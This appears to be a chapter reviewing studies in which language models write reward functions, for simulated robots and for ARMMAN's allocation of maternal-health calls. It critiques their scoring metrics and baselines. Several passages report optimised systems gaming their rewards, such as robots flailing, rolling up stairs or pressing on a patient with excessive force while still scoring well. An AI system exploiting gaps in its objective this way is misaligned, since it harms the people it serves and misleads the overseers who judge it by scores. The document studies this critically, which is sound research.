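People's preferences didn't always match the accuracy score either. On two tasks with a simulated ant, they preferred Sadikoglu and colleagues' robots to the competing robots overall, although some of the competing robots had more accurate footfalls. Across the three gaits that people judged, they chose the new method only between 51% (close to chance) and 63% of the time.

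### Robots trained on human-written rewards

The BIRD study had only two raters, both of them authors, so its ratings are weak evidence of what people in general think of a robot's style. The researchers acknowledge this, and argue that most people would agree with their negative findings, which is a safe assumption for the flailing humanoids. Two raters this close to the study are too few for subtler questions, such as which of two drawer-opening arms moves better. Their knowledge of the study may also have made them stricter, but this is unlikely to have favoured one method, because they didn't know which method had produced each clip.

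A larger gap is that the raters saw no robot trained on a reference reward. According to the paper's appendix on the ratings, every clip shows a robot from one of the automated methods. The study is good evidence that a robot can score well and still behave in ways its owners would reject, but it is no evidence that human-written rewards produce better behaviour. Adding clips of robots trained on the reference rewards, without telling the raters which they were, would have tested this with little extra work.

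The human-written rewards might not have done better. On HumanoidBench, the backward hop satisfies the reference reward, so a robot trained directly on that reward could easily learn something just as odd.

*ROOT* compares a model-written reward with a hand-engineered one on a real four-legged robot. The controller trained on the model-written reward trotted more steadily, with more regular steps and more consistent timing between diagonal legs. But the model-written reward was specifically for trotting, while the hand-engineered one was for locomotion in general, and the comparison used sensor data, not human ratings.

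*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) gives stronger evidence that hand-written rewards can leave the same gap. The researchers trained two simulated humanoids on the same simple hand-written rewards, mainly for moving forward. The first learned from the reward alone, while the second used a controller that had already learned to imitate recordings of human movement. The two earned similar rewards on most tasks, but when 46 students compared short clips of them, they never rated the first humanoid as more natural and rated the two as equal in only 4% of responses. On a staircase, the first humanoid earned a higher reward than the second by rolling up the steps.

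## Rewards for allocating health-worker calls: the Decision-Language Model

The formula that scores the result matters more when a language model writes a reward for allocating phone calls than when it writes one for a humanoid robot. Anyone watching a video can tell that a robot is flailing, but it is much harder to tell that a list of calls goes to the wrong people.

ARMMAN is an Indian non-profit that sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages with health advice. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of five years of joint work between ARMMAN and AI researchers, reports that about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers phone some of the women each week to answer questions and encourage them to keep listening. There are far too few workers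 to phone everyone, so since April 2022 a program called SAHELI has chosen whom they call.

### How a restless bandit chooses

SAHELI treats the choice as a restless bandit problem. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), a gambler with a few coins must decide which of many machines to play. In the restless version, the machines keep changing even when nobody plays them. Each mother takes the place of a machine. She counts as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. She may move between these states whether or not anyone phones her, but a call changes the odds.

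Suppose that a health worker can make one call this week and must choose among four mothers. The numbers are invented.

| Mother | This week | Chance of being engaged next week, no call | With a call | Gain from a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Engaged | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Bina | Not engaged | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Chitra | Engaged | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Devi (oldest age group) | Not engaged | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

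The default reward is 1 for each mother who is engaged and 0 for each who is not. If only next week mattered, the call should go to Bina, because it would raise her chance of listening the most. Asha is the most likely of the four to listen, but she will probably listen even without a call.

The real system also looks beyond the current week, since a mother who starts listening again may continue for months. It gives each mother a score called the Whittle index. The index is the smallest bonus, added to the planner's reward for not calling her this week, that would make not calling her as good as calling her. In the one-week example, the index equals the gain from a call, so Bina's is 0.40. Each week SAHELI ranks the mothers by index and lists the highest-ranked ones, up to the number the health workers can call.

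A reward that favours a group can change this ranking. If an engaged week counts double for mothers in the oldest age group, Devi's index doubles to 0.50 and she gets the call instead of Bina. This lowers the expected total by 0.15 engaged weeks. With a weight of 1.5, Devi's index would reach only 0.375 and Bina would still get the call. In this example, any weight above 1.6 gives the call to Devi.

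The default reward has a good record in the field. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, calls chosen by the bandit reduced the total drop in engagement by 32% compared with making no calls, while a simple rotation reduced it by 5%. Interviewers also surveyed 1,554 women three months after their due dates to check whether listening led to healthier behavior. About 31% of the women SAHELI had selected for calls were still taking calcium tablets, compared with 24% of the women in the control group whom it would have selected but who got no call. The survey tests the fitness metric against ARMMAN's goal, which is healthier mothers and babies, not just longer listening times.

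### Setting priorities with a sentence

The default reward counts every mother equally. If ARMMAN wants to favour a disadvantaged group, for instance when it expands into a new region, someone has to rewrite the reward. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed that a health official could instead describe the priority in a sentence and have a language model write the reward formula.

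The system, called the Decision-Language Model, gives this preference prompt to Google's Gemini Pro, along with a list of what the programme records about each mother: her age group, language, education, income, preferred time for calls, and whether she, her husband or her family owns the phone. Gemini writes two candidate rewards, each a single line of code. For each candidate, the researchers then train a policy in a simulator, using a neural network in place of the Whittle index.

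In the next step, called reflection, Gemini reads a summary of what each of the two policies achieved. Each summary lists the share of all engaged weeks that came from each group, such as 28% from mothers aged 51 to 60. Gemini picks the candidate that seems to fit the prompt better and receives that candidate again when it writes the next pair. Over two rounds, Gemini writes four candidates.

This test is fairer than Eureka's in one respect, because Gemini is never given the score used in the final comparison. With only four candidates to choose from, the winner's result is also unlikely to owe much to luck.

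The simulator uses records of 7,668 mothers whom ARMMAN followed for seven weeks in 2022, and each run draws 48 of them. Only about 20% of the 7,668 received a call, so the effect of a call on the rest must be estimated from other women's responses.

### Sixteen prompts and a ceiling of one

To score the results, Behari and colleagues wrote a formula for each of 16 prompts to represent its true meaning. They call this the base reward. It plays the part of F, and the score is the mean normalised reward:

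score = (R − random) / (base − random)

Each term is the amount of base reward a policy collects. R is for the policy under test, "random" is for a policy that calls mothers at random, and "base" is for a policy trained directly on the base reward. If the random policy collects 100, the base policy 140 and the policy under test 137, the score is 37/40, or about 0.93.

The table shows the scores over 200 runs per prompt. The first two columns summarise each prompt and the formula that stands for it.

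| The prompt asks to favour | The base reward favours | Default reward | Model, no reflection | Model, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The oldest | Ages 51–60 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Bottom 12.5% by income | Income up to 5,000 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Hindi speakers | Hindi speakers | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Low education | Illiterate mothers | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Youngest and oldest | Ages 10–20 and 51–60 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
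| Middle 40% by income | Income of 10,001–25,000 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Women without their own phone | Husband's or family's phone | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Poor younger mothers | Young, illiterate mothers | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Middle-aged Marathi speakers | Marathi speakers aged 31–50 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Those who work early and late | Call slots 8:30–10:30 am and 12:30–3:30 pm | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
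| The very lowest earners | Income up to 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| NGO-registered, calls before 10:30 am | The same | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| NGO-registered, calls 10:30 am–12:30 pm | The same | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| NGO-registered, calls 12:30–3:30 pm | The same | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| NGO-registered, calls after 7 pm | The same | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Technical trouble reaching the phone | Husband's or family's phone | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

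Behari and colleagues report average scores of 0.93 for the model's rewards with reflection, 0.87 without it, and 0.57 for the default reward. The scores in the paper's table average 0.92 with reflection and 0.85 without it, perhaps because the main text pools the runs differently. Reflection significantly improved the score on eight prompts. By the same tests, it significantly lowered the score on two, one about the youngest and oldest mothers and the other about late-morning calls.

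Based on these results, the paper claims "near human-level" policy tuning. The base reward serves as the human standard in this claim, and it is also used to score the other rewards. As with the reference rewards in BIRD, another reward can score higher only because training is imperfect. Apart from noise, the highest possible score is 1, so the study could not have shown a model outperforming a human.

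Beating the default reward on all 16 prompts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the default reward was never meant to favour anyone. No competent person asked to favour Hindi speakers would submit it. It is a useful baseline for what happens if ARMMAN changes nothing, but it does not represent what a person would write in response to the prompt. To compare the model with people, the researchers would have had to give the same 16 prompts to several people, ideally ARMMAN staff, and score their rewards in the same way. Some of those rewards would probably have scored below 1 too, because the people writing them would have read the prompts differently from the researchers.

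### A slight preference for the oldest

One of the prompts reads "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." Its base reward is

R = 0.1s + 2s × oldest

where s is 1 if the mother is engaged, and "oldest" is 1 if she is between 51 and 60. (The paper doesn't explain why a programme for pregnant women and new mothers has an age group this old.) An engaged mother in this group earns 2.1 and any other engaged mother earns 0.1, so the formula values her 21 times as much. It would give up 20 engaged weeks among the other mothers to gain one in the oldest group.

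As an example of what Gemini wrote after reflection, the paper gives

R = s + 0.2s × oldest

which values an engaged mother in the oldest group 1.2 times as much as any other. Most people would say that this is closer to "slightly". The problem isn't limited to this prompt. All 16 prompts ask for a slight preference, and all 16 base rewards use the same weights, 0.1 and 2.

Yet the score for this prompt with reflection is 0.99. The bandit example suggests how rewards this different can lead to similar calls. Calls depend on the order of the mothers' indices, not the size of the gaps between them. If Devi's gain from a call were 0.35, a weight of 1.2 would raise her index to 0.42, just above Bina's 0.40, and she would get the call under either formula. With her original gain of 0.25, a weight of 1.2 gives her an index of 0.30 and Bina gets the call, while a weight of 21 gives Devi 5.25 and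 she gets it. The formulas agree only if there are few mothers for whom the choice of weight changes the result in this way. They also agree when a draw of 48 includes no mother from the oldest group, because both then treat everyone alike.

A weight of 1.2 still probably didn't produce the 0.99. The default reward is the same formula with a weight of 1, and it scores 0.41. For an extra 20% to raise the score that much, almost all of the relevant older mothers would have to be just below the cut-off for a call. A simpler explanation is that Gemini wrote different rewards in different runs, many with larger weights. The score covers 200 runs, and the printed formula is a single example with no separate score.

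A sample of Gemini's reflection on this prompt supports this. One candidate reward gives mothers aged 31 to 60 about 2.3 times the weight of other mothers, and the other gives 21 times the weight to those aged 41 to 60. Mothers aged 51 to 60 account for 28% of engaged weeks under the first and 32% under the second. The second weight is nine times as large and covers a narrower group, but it raised their share by less than four percentage points. Once a weight is past the tipping point for most of a group, increasing it further has little effect.

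This also offers some defence of the base reward. Its weight of 21 may shift the calls only modestly, and a health official would care about the calls, not the formula. But no one can say whether the shift is modest until the researchers show how many more calls the oldest mothers get and how much engagement the others lose.

Gemini also had some help with the weights. The sample instructions in the paper's appendix include a worked example for a different request, to favour mothers who are both older and richer:

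R = 0.1s + 2s × (oldest and richest)

These are the base reward's weights, and the example identifies which feature means "older". Gemini could reproduce the base reward for the oldest mothers exactly by deleting two words. Several of the printed candidates reuse the weights 0.1 and 2. High scores may therefore partly reflect how closely Gemini followed the example rather than how well it turned "slightly" into a number. Running the same prompts with different weights in the example would show how much this matters.

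### Who has trouble reaching the phone?

Another prompt asks Gemini to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone" that could mean a mother is at risk, and to give such mothers a slight preference. The researchers' formula treats a mother as facing these challenges if the phone belongs to her husband or family. They use the same formula for the prompt about women who don't own a phone.

In the paper's example, Gemini's first reward favours mothers who are illiterate, use their husband's phone or prefer evening calls. After reflection, the reward favours mothers who use their husband's phone and registered through either an NGO, ARMMAN or a third type of organisation. Mothers registered through the first two account for every week of engagement in the paper's sample outputs, so the registration condition probably excludes almost nobody. The revised reward therefore in effect favours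 mothers who use their husband's phone and leaves out those who use a family phone.

Behari and colleagues treat the difference from their formula as a misreading caused by an ambiguous prompt, but their own reading is not obviously right. A mother who has to borrow a phone may well miss messages. Illiteracy matters less for spoken messages, though it could make it harder to use a phone's menus or return a missed call. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues mention unreliable networks as another reason that women stop listening, and no feature on the list records network coverage. The health workers who make the calls could settle which reading is right. Behari and colleagues consulted ARMMAN to make sure that the prompts reflected real goals, but they appear to have written the formulas themselves.

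Some of the other formulas are also debatable:

- For mothers who "likely work early in the morning and late at night", the base reward favours those who want calls between 8:30 and 10:30 am or between 12:30 and 3:30 pm. If these are the hours when they work, the afternoon slot is wrong. If they are the hours when they are free, the morning slot is.
- For the middle 40% of the population by income, the base reward starts at 10,001. In the paper's sample outputs, mothers below that level account for 51% to 67% of engaged weeks, so much of the real middle probably falls outside the formula.

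A model that read these prompts more sensibly than the researchers did would lose marks for it.

Despite the ambiguity, the phone prompt scores 0.92 with reflection. This is surprising, because only 6% of the features in Gemini's rewards also appear in the researchers' base reward, a measure they call precision. They suggest that Gemini may have found substitute features that tend to go along with sharing a phone.

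Precision may be low partly because equivalent features count as misses. The prompt about women who don't own a phone is hardly ambiguous, but precision is also only 11%, even though the score is 0.97. Gemini could have favoured every mother for whom "phone owner: woman" is false. That picks out the same women as the researchers' formula but uses a different feature, so it would count as a miss.

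The sample of Gemini's reflection on the phone prompt suggests another explanation, which casts more doubt on the test. One of the two candidates favours mothers aged 31 to 50 who use a husband's or family phone. The other gives its largest bonuses to mothers aged 10 to 30, with smaller ones for speaking Gujarati and for using a family phone. Their age preferences are nearly opposite, but mothers aged 21 to 30 account for 84% of engaged weeks under the first and 85% under the second. Women without their own phone account for 65% and 66%, respectively.

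In that draw, the choice of reward hardly affected the outcome. Many mothers listen, or don't, regardless of who gets a call, and the summary counts all their engaged weeks together. Gemini therefore had very little information for choosing between the two rewards. The paper proves that a language model could in principle find good weights by trial and error, but the proof assumes that the model rates an outcome more highly whenever the weights get closer to the true ones. That is hard when two very different rewards produce almost the same summary. Listing who received calls, instead of who was engaged, would show the effect of each reward much more clearly.

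### Newer models and the missing field test

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, tested the Decision-Language Model again with a newer model, Gemini 2.0, on 2,100 simulated mothers and 210 calls a week. They wanted to know whether a small open model trained for the task could replace Gemini, since a non-profit may not want to send sensitive data to an outside company. On the 2024 study's base rewards, the Decision-Language Model averaged 6,073, and the small models averaged between 5,465 and 5,905. The paper gives no result for training on the base rewards, so we can't tell whether Gemini 2.0 came any closer to the ceiling.

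Kim and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each allocation with a reference allocation. The Decision-Language Model won 25% of the time, more often than any of the small models. The references had an advantage because they came from rewards that GPT-4o-mini had preferred. The researchers warn that such judgments are hard to obtain reliably for this task, partly because requests like "prioritize older individuals" are ambiguous. Their examples illustrate this difficulty, as even the more cautious of two small models adds a bonus for low education when the prompt favours young and elderly mothers.

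Other researchers object to letting the model write the whole reward. Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, argue that a new reward may sacrifice the goal that an organisation spent years refining, which for ARMMAN is total engagement. Tambe is also an author of the 2024 study, so this is not hostile criticism. Their system keeps the original reward and has a language model write only an additional term:

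R = original reward + preference term

It reports both the original goal and the coverage of the favoured group after each revision. In one example, a revision raises coverage from 22.0% to 27.5% and lowers the original measure from 82.4 to 80.7. An official can use those figures to decide whether the trade-off is worth it. The score in the 2024 study doesn't show this trade-off, because it combines both goals in one number and gives most of the mothers a weight of 0.1. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) raises the same concern about language-model rewards in general, and adds that turning expert advice into a numerical reward can take considerable effort and expertise even when the original goal is kept. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) criticise the Decision-Language Model for how it handles prompts that favour two groups, and for side effects on groups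 that the prompt doesn't mention.

These ARMMAN experiments were all simulations. Behari and colleagues did not deploy their system, and they say any real use would need field testing, ethical approval and health experts to monitor the results. They tested only English prompts. The April 2026 review of SAHELI mentions steering by language model as a research direction, but the field trials it describes all used the default reward. There is evidence that calls chosen with the default reward changed what some mothers did after giving birth, but there is none yet on how mothers fare when a language model writes the reward.

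## Prompts that favour two groups at once: the Social Choice Language Model

A health official who can set priorities for phone calls by writing a sentence may well name two groups, such as older mothers and mothers on low incomes. Because calls are scarce, calling someone in one group often means not calling someone in the other. A single score for the whole allocation doesn't show how each group fared, and it fixes how much one group's loss counts against the other's gain without anyone having chosen that trade-off. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues found that the Decision-Language Model handled such requests badly, and they designed a system in which a person chooses the rule for weighing the groups against each other.

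### Paying for both or for either

Suppose the prompt is "favour older mothers and favour low-income mothers". As before, s is 1 if a mother is engaged, while "old" and "poor" are 1 for mothers in those groups and 0 for everyone else. One way to turn the prompt into a reward is to multiply:

R = s × old × poor

Another is to add:

R = (s × old) + (s × poor)

The product formula gives a reward only for mothers in both groups. The sum formula gives 1 for a mother in just one group and 2 for a mother in both. In the invented example below, each mother's index is her gain from a call multiplied by her reward under the formula.

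| Mother | Old | Poor | Gain from a call | Index, product | Index, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esha | Yes | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Farah | Yes | No | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Gita | No | Yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hema | No | No | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

A single call would go to Esha under the product and to Farah under the sum. With three calls, the sum ranks Farah, Gita and Esha highest. The product ranks Esha first but ties everyone else, because the other indices are all zero. If few mothers belong to both groups, most of the week's calls under the product therefore go out more or less at random.

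"And" can be read either way in English, though some phrasings favour one reading. One prompt in the paper's appendix asks the model to focus on young mothers "and also" on those with low education, which suggests the sum. But both candidate rewards printed for this prompt are products. They are the same formula written two ways and have identical simulated results, so Gemini's choice between them made no difference. The worked example in the instructions, for people who are "older and rich", is also a product, which may have encouraged this.

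### Where Gemini's choices fell

The researchers tested the Decision-Language Model on prompts with two requests. Gemini Pro wrote four candidate rewards in each of five rounds and chose among them by reflection, as before. The researchers then plotted the candidates by how much each favoured group gained.

The best candidates on such a plot form a trade-off curve called the Pareto frontier. Moving along the curve helps one group and hurts the other, so reasonable people could choose any point on it. There is no good reason to choose a candidate below the curve, because another candidate in the pool does at least as well for both groups and better for at least one.

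Some of Gemini's choices were scattered along the curve, and some of these strongly favoured one group even though the prompt treated both alike. Many other choices lay below the curve. In one example, where the two groups were older mothers and low-income mothers, Gemini's choice greatly helped one group but left the other worse off than under the default reward.

Groups that aren't mentioned in the prompt can lose too. When the prompt was only to favour low-income mothers, engagement among highly educated mothers fell, because income and education tend to go together. An official might accept that, since educated mothers may need the calls least, but wouldn't learn of it from the process. Such shifts can be large. In a simulation by Xiong and Tambe with equal numbers of high-income and low-income mothers, a request to "slightly prefer" the low-income half raised that half's share of calls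 from 22% to 75%.

### Separating the candidates from the choice

In the new system, the Social Choice Language Model, Gemini only writes the candidate rewards. A separate program scores each of the 20 candidates once for each request in the prompt. A welfare rule chosen by the user then combines the scores and selects the winner. The name comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn the preferences of several voters into one decision. Here the requests correspond to the voters and the rewards to the candidates.

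To score a candidate on "favour older mothers", the program gives only that request to the Decision-Language Model and uses the resulting reward to measure how well older mothers do. It then simulates the calls that the candidate leads to and compares how much of this reward they collect with how much the default calls collect. A score of 1.40 means 40% more than the default.

The measure is therefore also a reward that Gemini wrote, and Gemini can get rewards wrong. In a sample exchange in the appendix, it is asked to favour young mothers but writes a reward that favours mothers who finished grades 6 to 9, apparently because it used the wrong feature number. The search would probably discard many such mistakes. If it kept one, the program would score every candidate by how much it helped the wrong group of mothers.

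A cheaper version asks Gemini to rate from 1 to 5 how well each candidate and its simulated results fit each request. Kim and colleagues used a language model for similar judgments and expect such judgments to stay noisy however much data researchers collect. Rating a reward is difficult partly because its quality depends on the calls it leads to.

### Three welfare rules

Verma and colleagues offer the user three rules:

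- The utilitarian rule picks the reward with the highest sum of scores.
- The Nash rule picks the one with the highest product.
- The egalitarian rule picks the one whose lowest score is highest.

Suppose that a lopsided reward scores 1.40 for older mothers and 1.02 for low-income mothers, while a balanced reward scores 1.18 and 1.16.

| | Older | Low-income | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
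| Lopsided reward | 1.40 | 1.02 | 2.42 | 1.43 | 1.02 |
| Balanced reward | 1.18 | 1.16 | 2.34 | 1.37 | 1.16 |

The utilitarian and Nash rules pick the lopsided reward, and the egalitarian rule picks the balanced one. All three rules belong to one family, the generalised p-mean, which for two scores is

f = ( (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ) / 2 )^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks rewards as the sum does. As p approaches 0 it becomes the square root of the scores' product, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the lower score. Lower values of p give more weight to the group doing worse, so in this example the choice switches from the lopsided reward to the balanced one as p falls below about −1.7. No experiment can find the right value of p, because p reflects how much inequality between the groups the official will accept for a larger total. The user can also give one request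 more weight than another.

The Nash rule's choice also depends on how the scores are expressed. If they are written as changes from the default, the lopsided reward scores 0.40 and 0.02, with a product of 0.008, and the balanced reward scores 0.18 and 0.16, with a product of about 0.029. The rule now picks the balanced reward, although neither reward has changed. The paper defines its simulated scores as changes of this kind, but it also requires all scores to be positive, and a group that does worse than the default would have a negative score. The Nash rule behaved much like the utilitarian rule in the experiments, which suggests that the researchers converted the scores, but the paper doesn't explain how.

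In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) try to spare officials the choice of p. Their method finds a small set of policies that includes, for any p up to 1, at least one close to the best available. On ARMMAN's data, a single well-chosen policy reached at least 92% of the best possible welfare at every p they checked, and a pair reached 98%. A single policy picked at random reached 48%. On these data, avoiding a bad policy seems to matter more than choosing the exact p. Policies with similar welfare can still treat particular groups differently, so the researchers suggest showing officials how each age and education bracket would fare under each policy in the set.

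### How much inaccurate scores can cost

Verma and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from inaccurate scores. Suppose every measured score is between α and 1/α times the true one. If α = 0.9, for instance, each score is between 90% and about 111% of its true value. The argument has three steps:

1. The true welfare of the chosen reward is at least α times its measured welfare.
2. Its measured welfare is at least as high as that of the truly best reward, or the rule would not have chosen it.
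3. The measured welfare of the truly best reward is at least α times its true welfare.

The chosen reward therefore achieves at least α² of the best possible welfare. At α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%.

The guarantee is weak when the possible gains are small. If the best candidate would raise welfare to 1.20, or 20% above the default, the proof guarantees only 0.81 × 1.20 = 0.97, which is below the default. With a 10% error, the best candidate would have to reach about 1.23 to guarantee that the groups end up no worse off, on this measure, than if nobody had made a request. This is the worst case, and typical losses should be smaller.

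### Results for the favoured groups

In the main test, each simulation covers 2,100 people over 12 weeks, with 210 calls per week. Each of the 12 prompts combines two requests about age, income or education, such as favouring older people and favouring people with low incomes. The researchers ran every prompt on 15 instances, five from each of three data sets built on ARMMAN's records, and repeated the test on fully synthetic data.

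The table shows the average percentage change in engagement on ARMMAN's records, compared with the default reward. The paper reports the change for the worse-off of the two favoured groups and the sum of both groups' changes. The middle column is the difference between those two figures.

| Method | Worse-off favoured group | Better-off favoured group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one attempt | −7.3 | 6.4 | −0.9 |
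| Decision-Language Model | −5.3 | 11.5 | 6.2 |
| New system, utilitarian | 2.2 | 19.3 | 21.5 |
| New system, Nash | 2.1 | 18.5 | 20.6 |
| New system, egalitarian | 2.1 | 9.4 | 11.5 |

Asking the Decision-Language Model to favour two groups left one of them 5.3% worse off, on average, than making no request. The other group gained more than this one lost, so the loss does not show in the sum of the two changes. Advice in the prompt on how to read the simulation results made little difference. With the Social Choice Language Model, both groups gained on average under all three rules.

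The egalitarian rule is meant to protect whichever group does worse, but that group gained no more than under the utilitarian rule, and the better-off group gained only half as much. One likely reason is that the program selects rewards by Gemini's measure of each request, while the researchers judged the results by a different measure.

The version in which Gemini rates the candidates takes less computing but did much worse. With the utilitarian rule, it raised the sum by 8.7%, but the worse-off group lost 6.5%. The paper describes this version as better than all the earlier methods, which isn't true for the worse-off group on these data. Most of the new system's advantage therefore depends on simulating what happens to each group, which takes more computing than the Decision-Language Model needs.

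### Scoring the side effects

The same system can protect groups that the prompt doesn't name. The user adds requests such as "do not change the distribution for education", and the program scores each candidate on them as well.

To score a shift, the program uses the earth mover's distance, which multiplies the amount that has to move by how far it has to go. Suppose three education brackets produce 50%, 30% and 20% of engagement by default, and 40%, 30% and 30% under a new reward. A tenth of the engagement has moved up by two brackets, which gives a distance of 0.2. (The paper doesn't explain its own units.)

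This test adds six prompts with a single request to the 12 with two, and uses the utilitarian rule.

| Method | Gain for favoured groups (%) | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| Decision-Language Model, asked to avoid side effects | −0.3 | 0.276 |
| New system | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| New system, side effects scored | 15.4 | 0.099 |

Without the extra requests to spare other groups, the new system causes about as much unintended shift among them as the Decision-Language Model does. Using a program to score the side effects cut the shift by two thirds. Asking Gemini in words to avoid them hardly reduced it and wiped out the gain for the favoured groups. Gemini had to compare long lists of engagement figures by reading them, whereas the program does the arithmetic exactly.

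A newer model might handle such lists better but may not solve the whole problem. When Xiong and Tambe ran the Decision-Language Model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, total engagement and the favoured group's share of calls still varied widely from round to round.

For prompts with two requests, the gain in the table adds up the changes for both groups. Averaged over all 30 requests in the 18 prompts, 15.4% is about 9% per group, and 6.8% is about 4%. The shift of 0.099 also has an advantage seen in Eureka, because the program selected rewards for a low distance and the researchers then judged them by the same distance. The reduction in the simulation is still real, but a better-matched comparison would have put the Decision-Language Model's candidates through the same filter.

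Favouring some groups also lowers total engagement. Compared with the default reward, the total fell by 6.2% with the Decision-Language Model and by 5.4% with the Social Choice Language Model. When the user also asked to keep the total high, the loss shrank to 3.9%, but the favoured groups' gain fell from 13.1% to 8.9%.

### Who counts as low or high?

To judge the results, Verma and colleagues took "low" and "high" in a prompt to mean the lowest and highest bracket of each feature. A request to favour mothers of high age therefore succeeds if engagement rises among those aged 51 to 60. They did not reuse the scores from the selection step, because that would have given their own system an unfair advantage.

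Gemini's instructions gave no basis for this assumption. In the synthetic tests, they even allowed "low" to mean either the lowest bracket or the lowest three. A reward that spread its help over the lowest three brackets therefore followed the instructions but could still lose marks.

The paper also gives results for broader readings. These are the summed changes on ARMMAN's records, in percent:

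| Method | One bracket | Two brackets | Three brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.2 | −0.5 | −8.7 |
| New system, utilitarian | 21.5 | 10.6 | −3.4 |
| New system, egalitarian | 11.5 | 7.9 | −0.4 |

The researchers describe the trends as very similar, and the new system stays ahead. But under the broadest reading, every method leaves the favoured groups worse off in total than the default reward does. That reading is often too broad to be fair, because mothers in the three lowest income brackets account for about 85% of all engagement in the paper's sample outputs, and a group that large is bound to lose when the total falls. The two-bracket reading is harder to dismiss, and under it the utilitarian rule's gain is half as large.

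The narrow reading has the opposite problem. Mothers aged 51 to 60 account for only about 1% of engagement in the same outputs, and so do mothers with incomes above 30,000. If their share of the population is similar, each group has about 20 of the 2,100 people, and health workers could phone everyone in either group every week and have 190 calls left. A large percentage gain is therefore easy to achieve, but a 20% gain for one of these groups would add only 0.2% to total engagement, which an official might not think worth a loss of around 5% elsewhere.

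The effects of the calls were also invented. Because so few mothers in ARMMAN's records had received calls, the researchers generated the effects from a formula with a weight for each feature:

effect = (a × age) − (1.5 × income) + (e × education) + noise

Each feature runs from 0 to 1. The weights a and e are 0.8 and 1 in one data set, 10 and 1 in another, and 1 and 10 in the last. The researchers therefore built the data so that calls work better for mothers who are older, poorer or better educated. With a weight of 10, the formula gives a mother halfway up the age scale an effect of about 5, although a probability can't rise by more than 1. The researchers must have capped or rescaled these values, but the paper doesn't explain how. The experiments compare ways of choosing a reward when the trade-offs are known, and the sizes of the gains depend on the effects the researchers chose.

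The comparison included no reward written by a person for the prompt. A person could plausibly write one in a single line, such as the default reward plus an equal bonus for each favoured group, and try 20 sizes of bonus in the simulator. The results therefore show that scoring each request separately beats leaving the choice to Gemini, but not that either approach beats an expert.

### Learning rewards from experts' goals

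Health experts may find it easier to say what should change across the whole population than to write a formula for the reward. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, start from such goals, without a language model. They learned from interviews with ARMMAN's staff that planning calls with the default reward gave similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications.

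Their system, WHIRL, uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain examples of good decisions. Nobody could plan ten weeks of calls by hand for the 2,127 mothers in the study, so the expert gives a general instruction, such as moving calls from low-risk to high-risk mothers. A program edits the record of past calls to follow that instruction, picking mothers at random within each category. WHIRL then adjusts the reward for each mother until the planner would be likely to make the calls in the edited record.

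The researchers compared WHIRL's rewards with a simple one they wrote themselves. It gave 0.3 for a low-risk mother whether or not she listened, so calling her gained nothing, and it kept the default reward for high-risk mothers. In simulation, 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers had no chance of getting a call under the hand-written reward, compared with seven under WHIRL's. Ten weeks of calls, at 71 a week, would have been enough to phone each of the 597 once, but the hand-written reward counted only engagement, so the planner kept calling the mothers who responded best.

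This is a good example of an expert's formula missing something its authors cared about, although the formula was one quick attempt. The comparison also favours WHIRL, because the instruction mentioned only moving calls to high-risk mothers, and the even spread came from how the program edits the records. Jain and colleagues don't report which reward led high-risk mothers to listen more.

More calls don't always lead to much more listening. In another simulation, when the instruction was to favour mothers with little education or without their own phone, the less educated mothers received 25% more calls but listened only 0.4% more. When the instruction was to favour the mothers whose listening responded most to calls, those mothers listened 11% more. An official who wants to help a disadvantaged group therefore has to decide whether to aim for a fair share of calls or for as much listening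 as possible.

In WHIRL, the service-call manager makes that decision. The manager sees a forecast of who would get calls and who would listen, and can reject the new rewards before anyone uses them. *PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool for rewards written by a language model. A health worker types a preference and sees how the resulting reward would change outcomes for each demographic group. So far, this has been done only in a simulated version of the programme.

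## When a higher score is evidence of better alignment

A health worker who can see what a new reward would do for each group of mothers can judge whether she wants it. Most comparisons of model-written and human-written rewards offer only a score, and readers have to infer the rest. Inferring from a higher F that a reward serves the intent better takes several assumptions, each of which is doubtful in at least one of the studies:

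- F still tracks the intent at the scores the robots reach. On HumanoidBench, some robots with high scores flailed instead of walking.
- The search did not exploit gaps in F. The robot arm that pressed on a patient with over 3,000 newtons still earned most of the reference reward.
- The human expert was aiming at the same F. NVIDIA's reward for Humanoid also pays for good posture and low effort, which F ignores.
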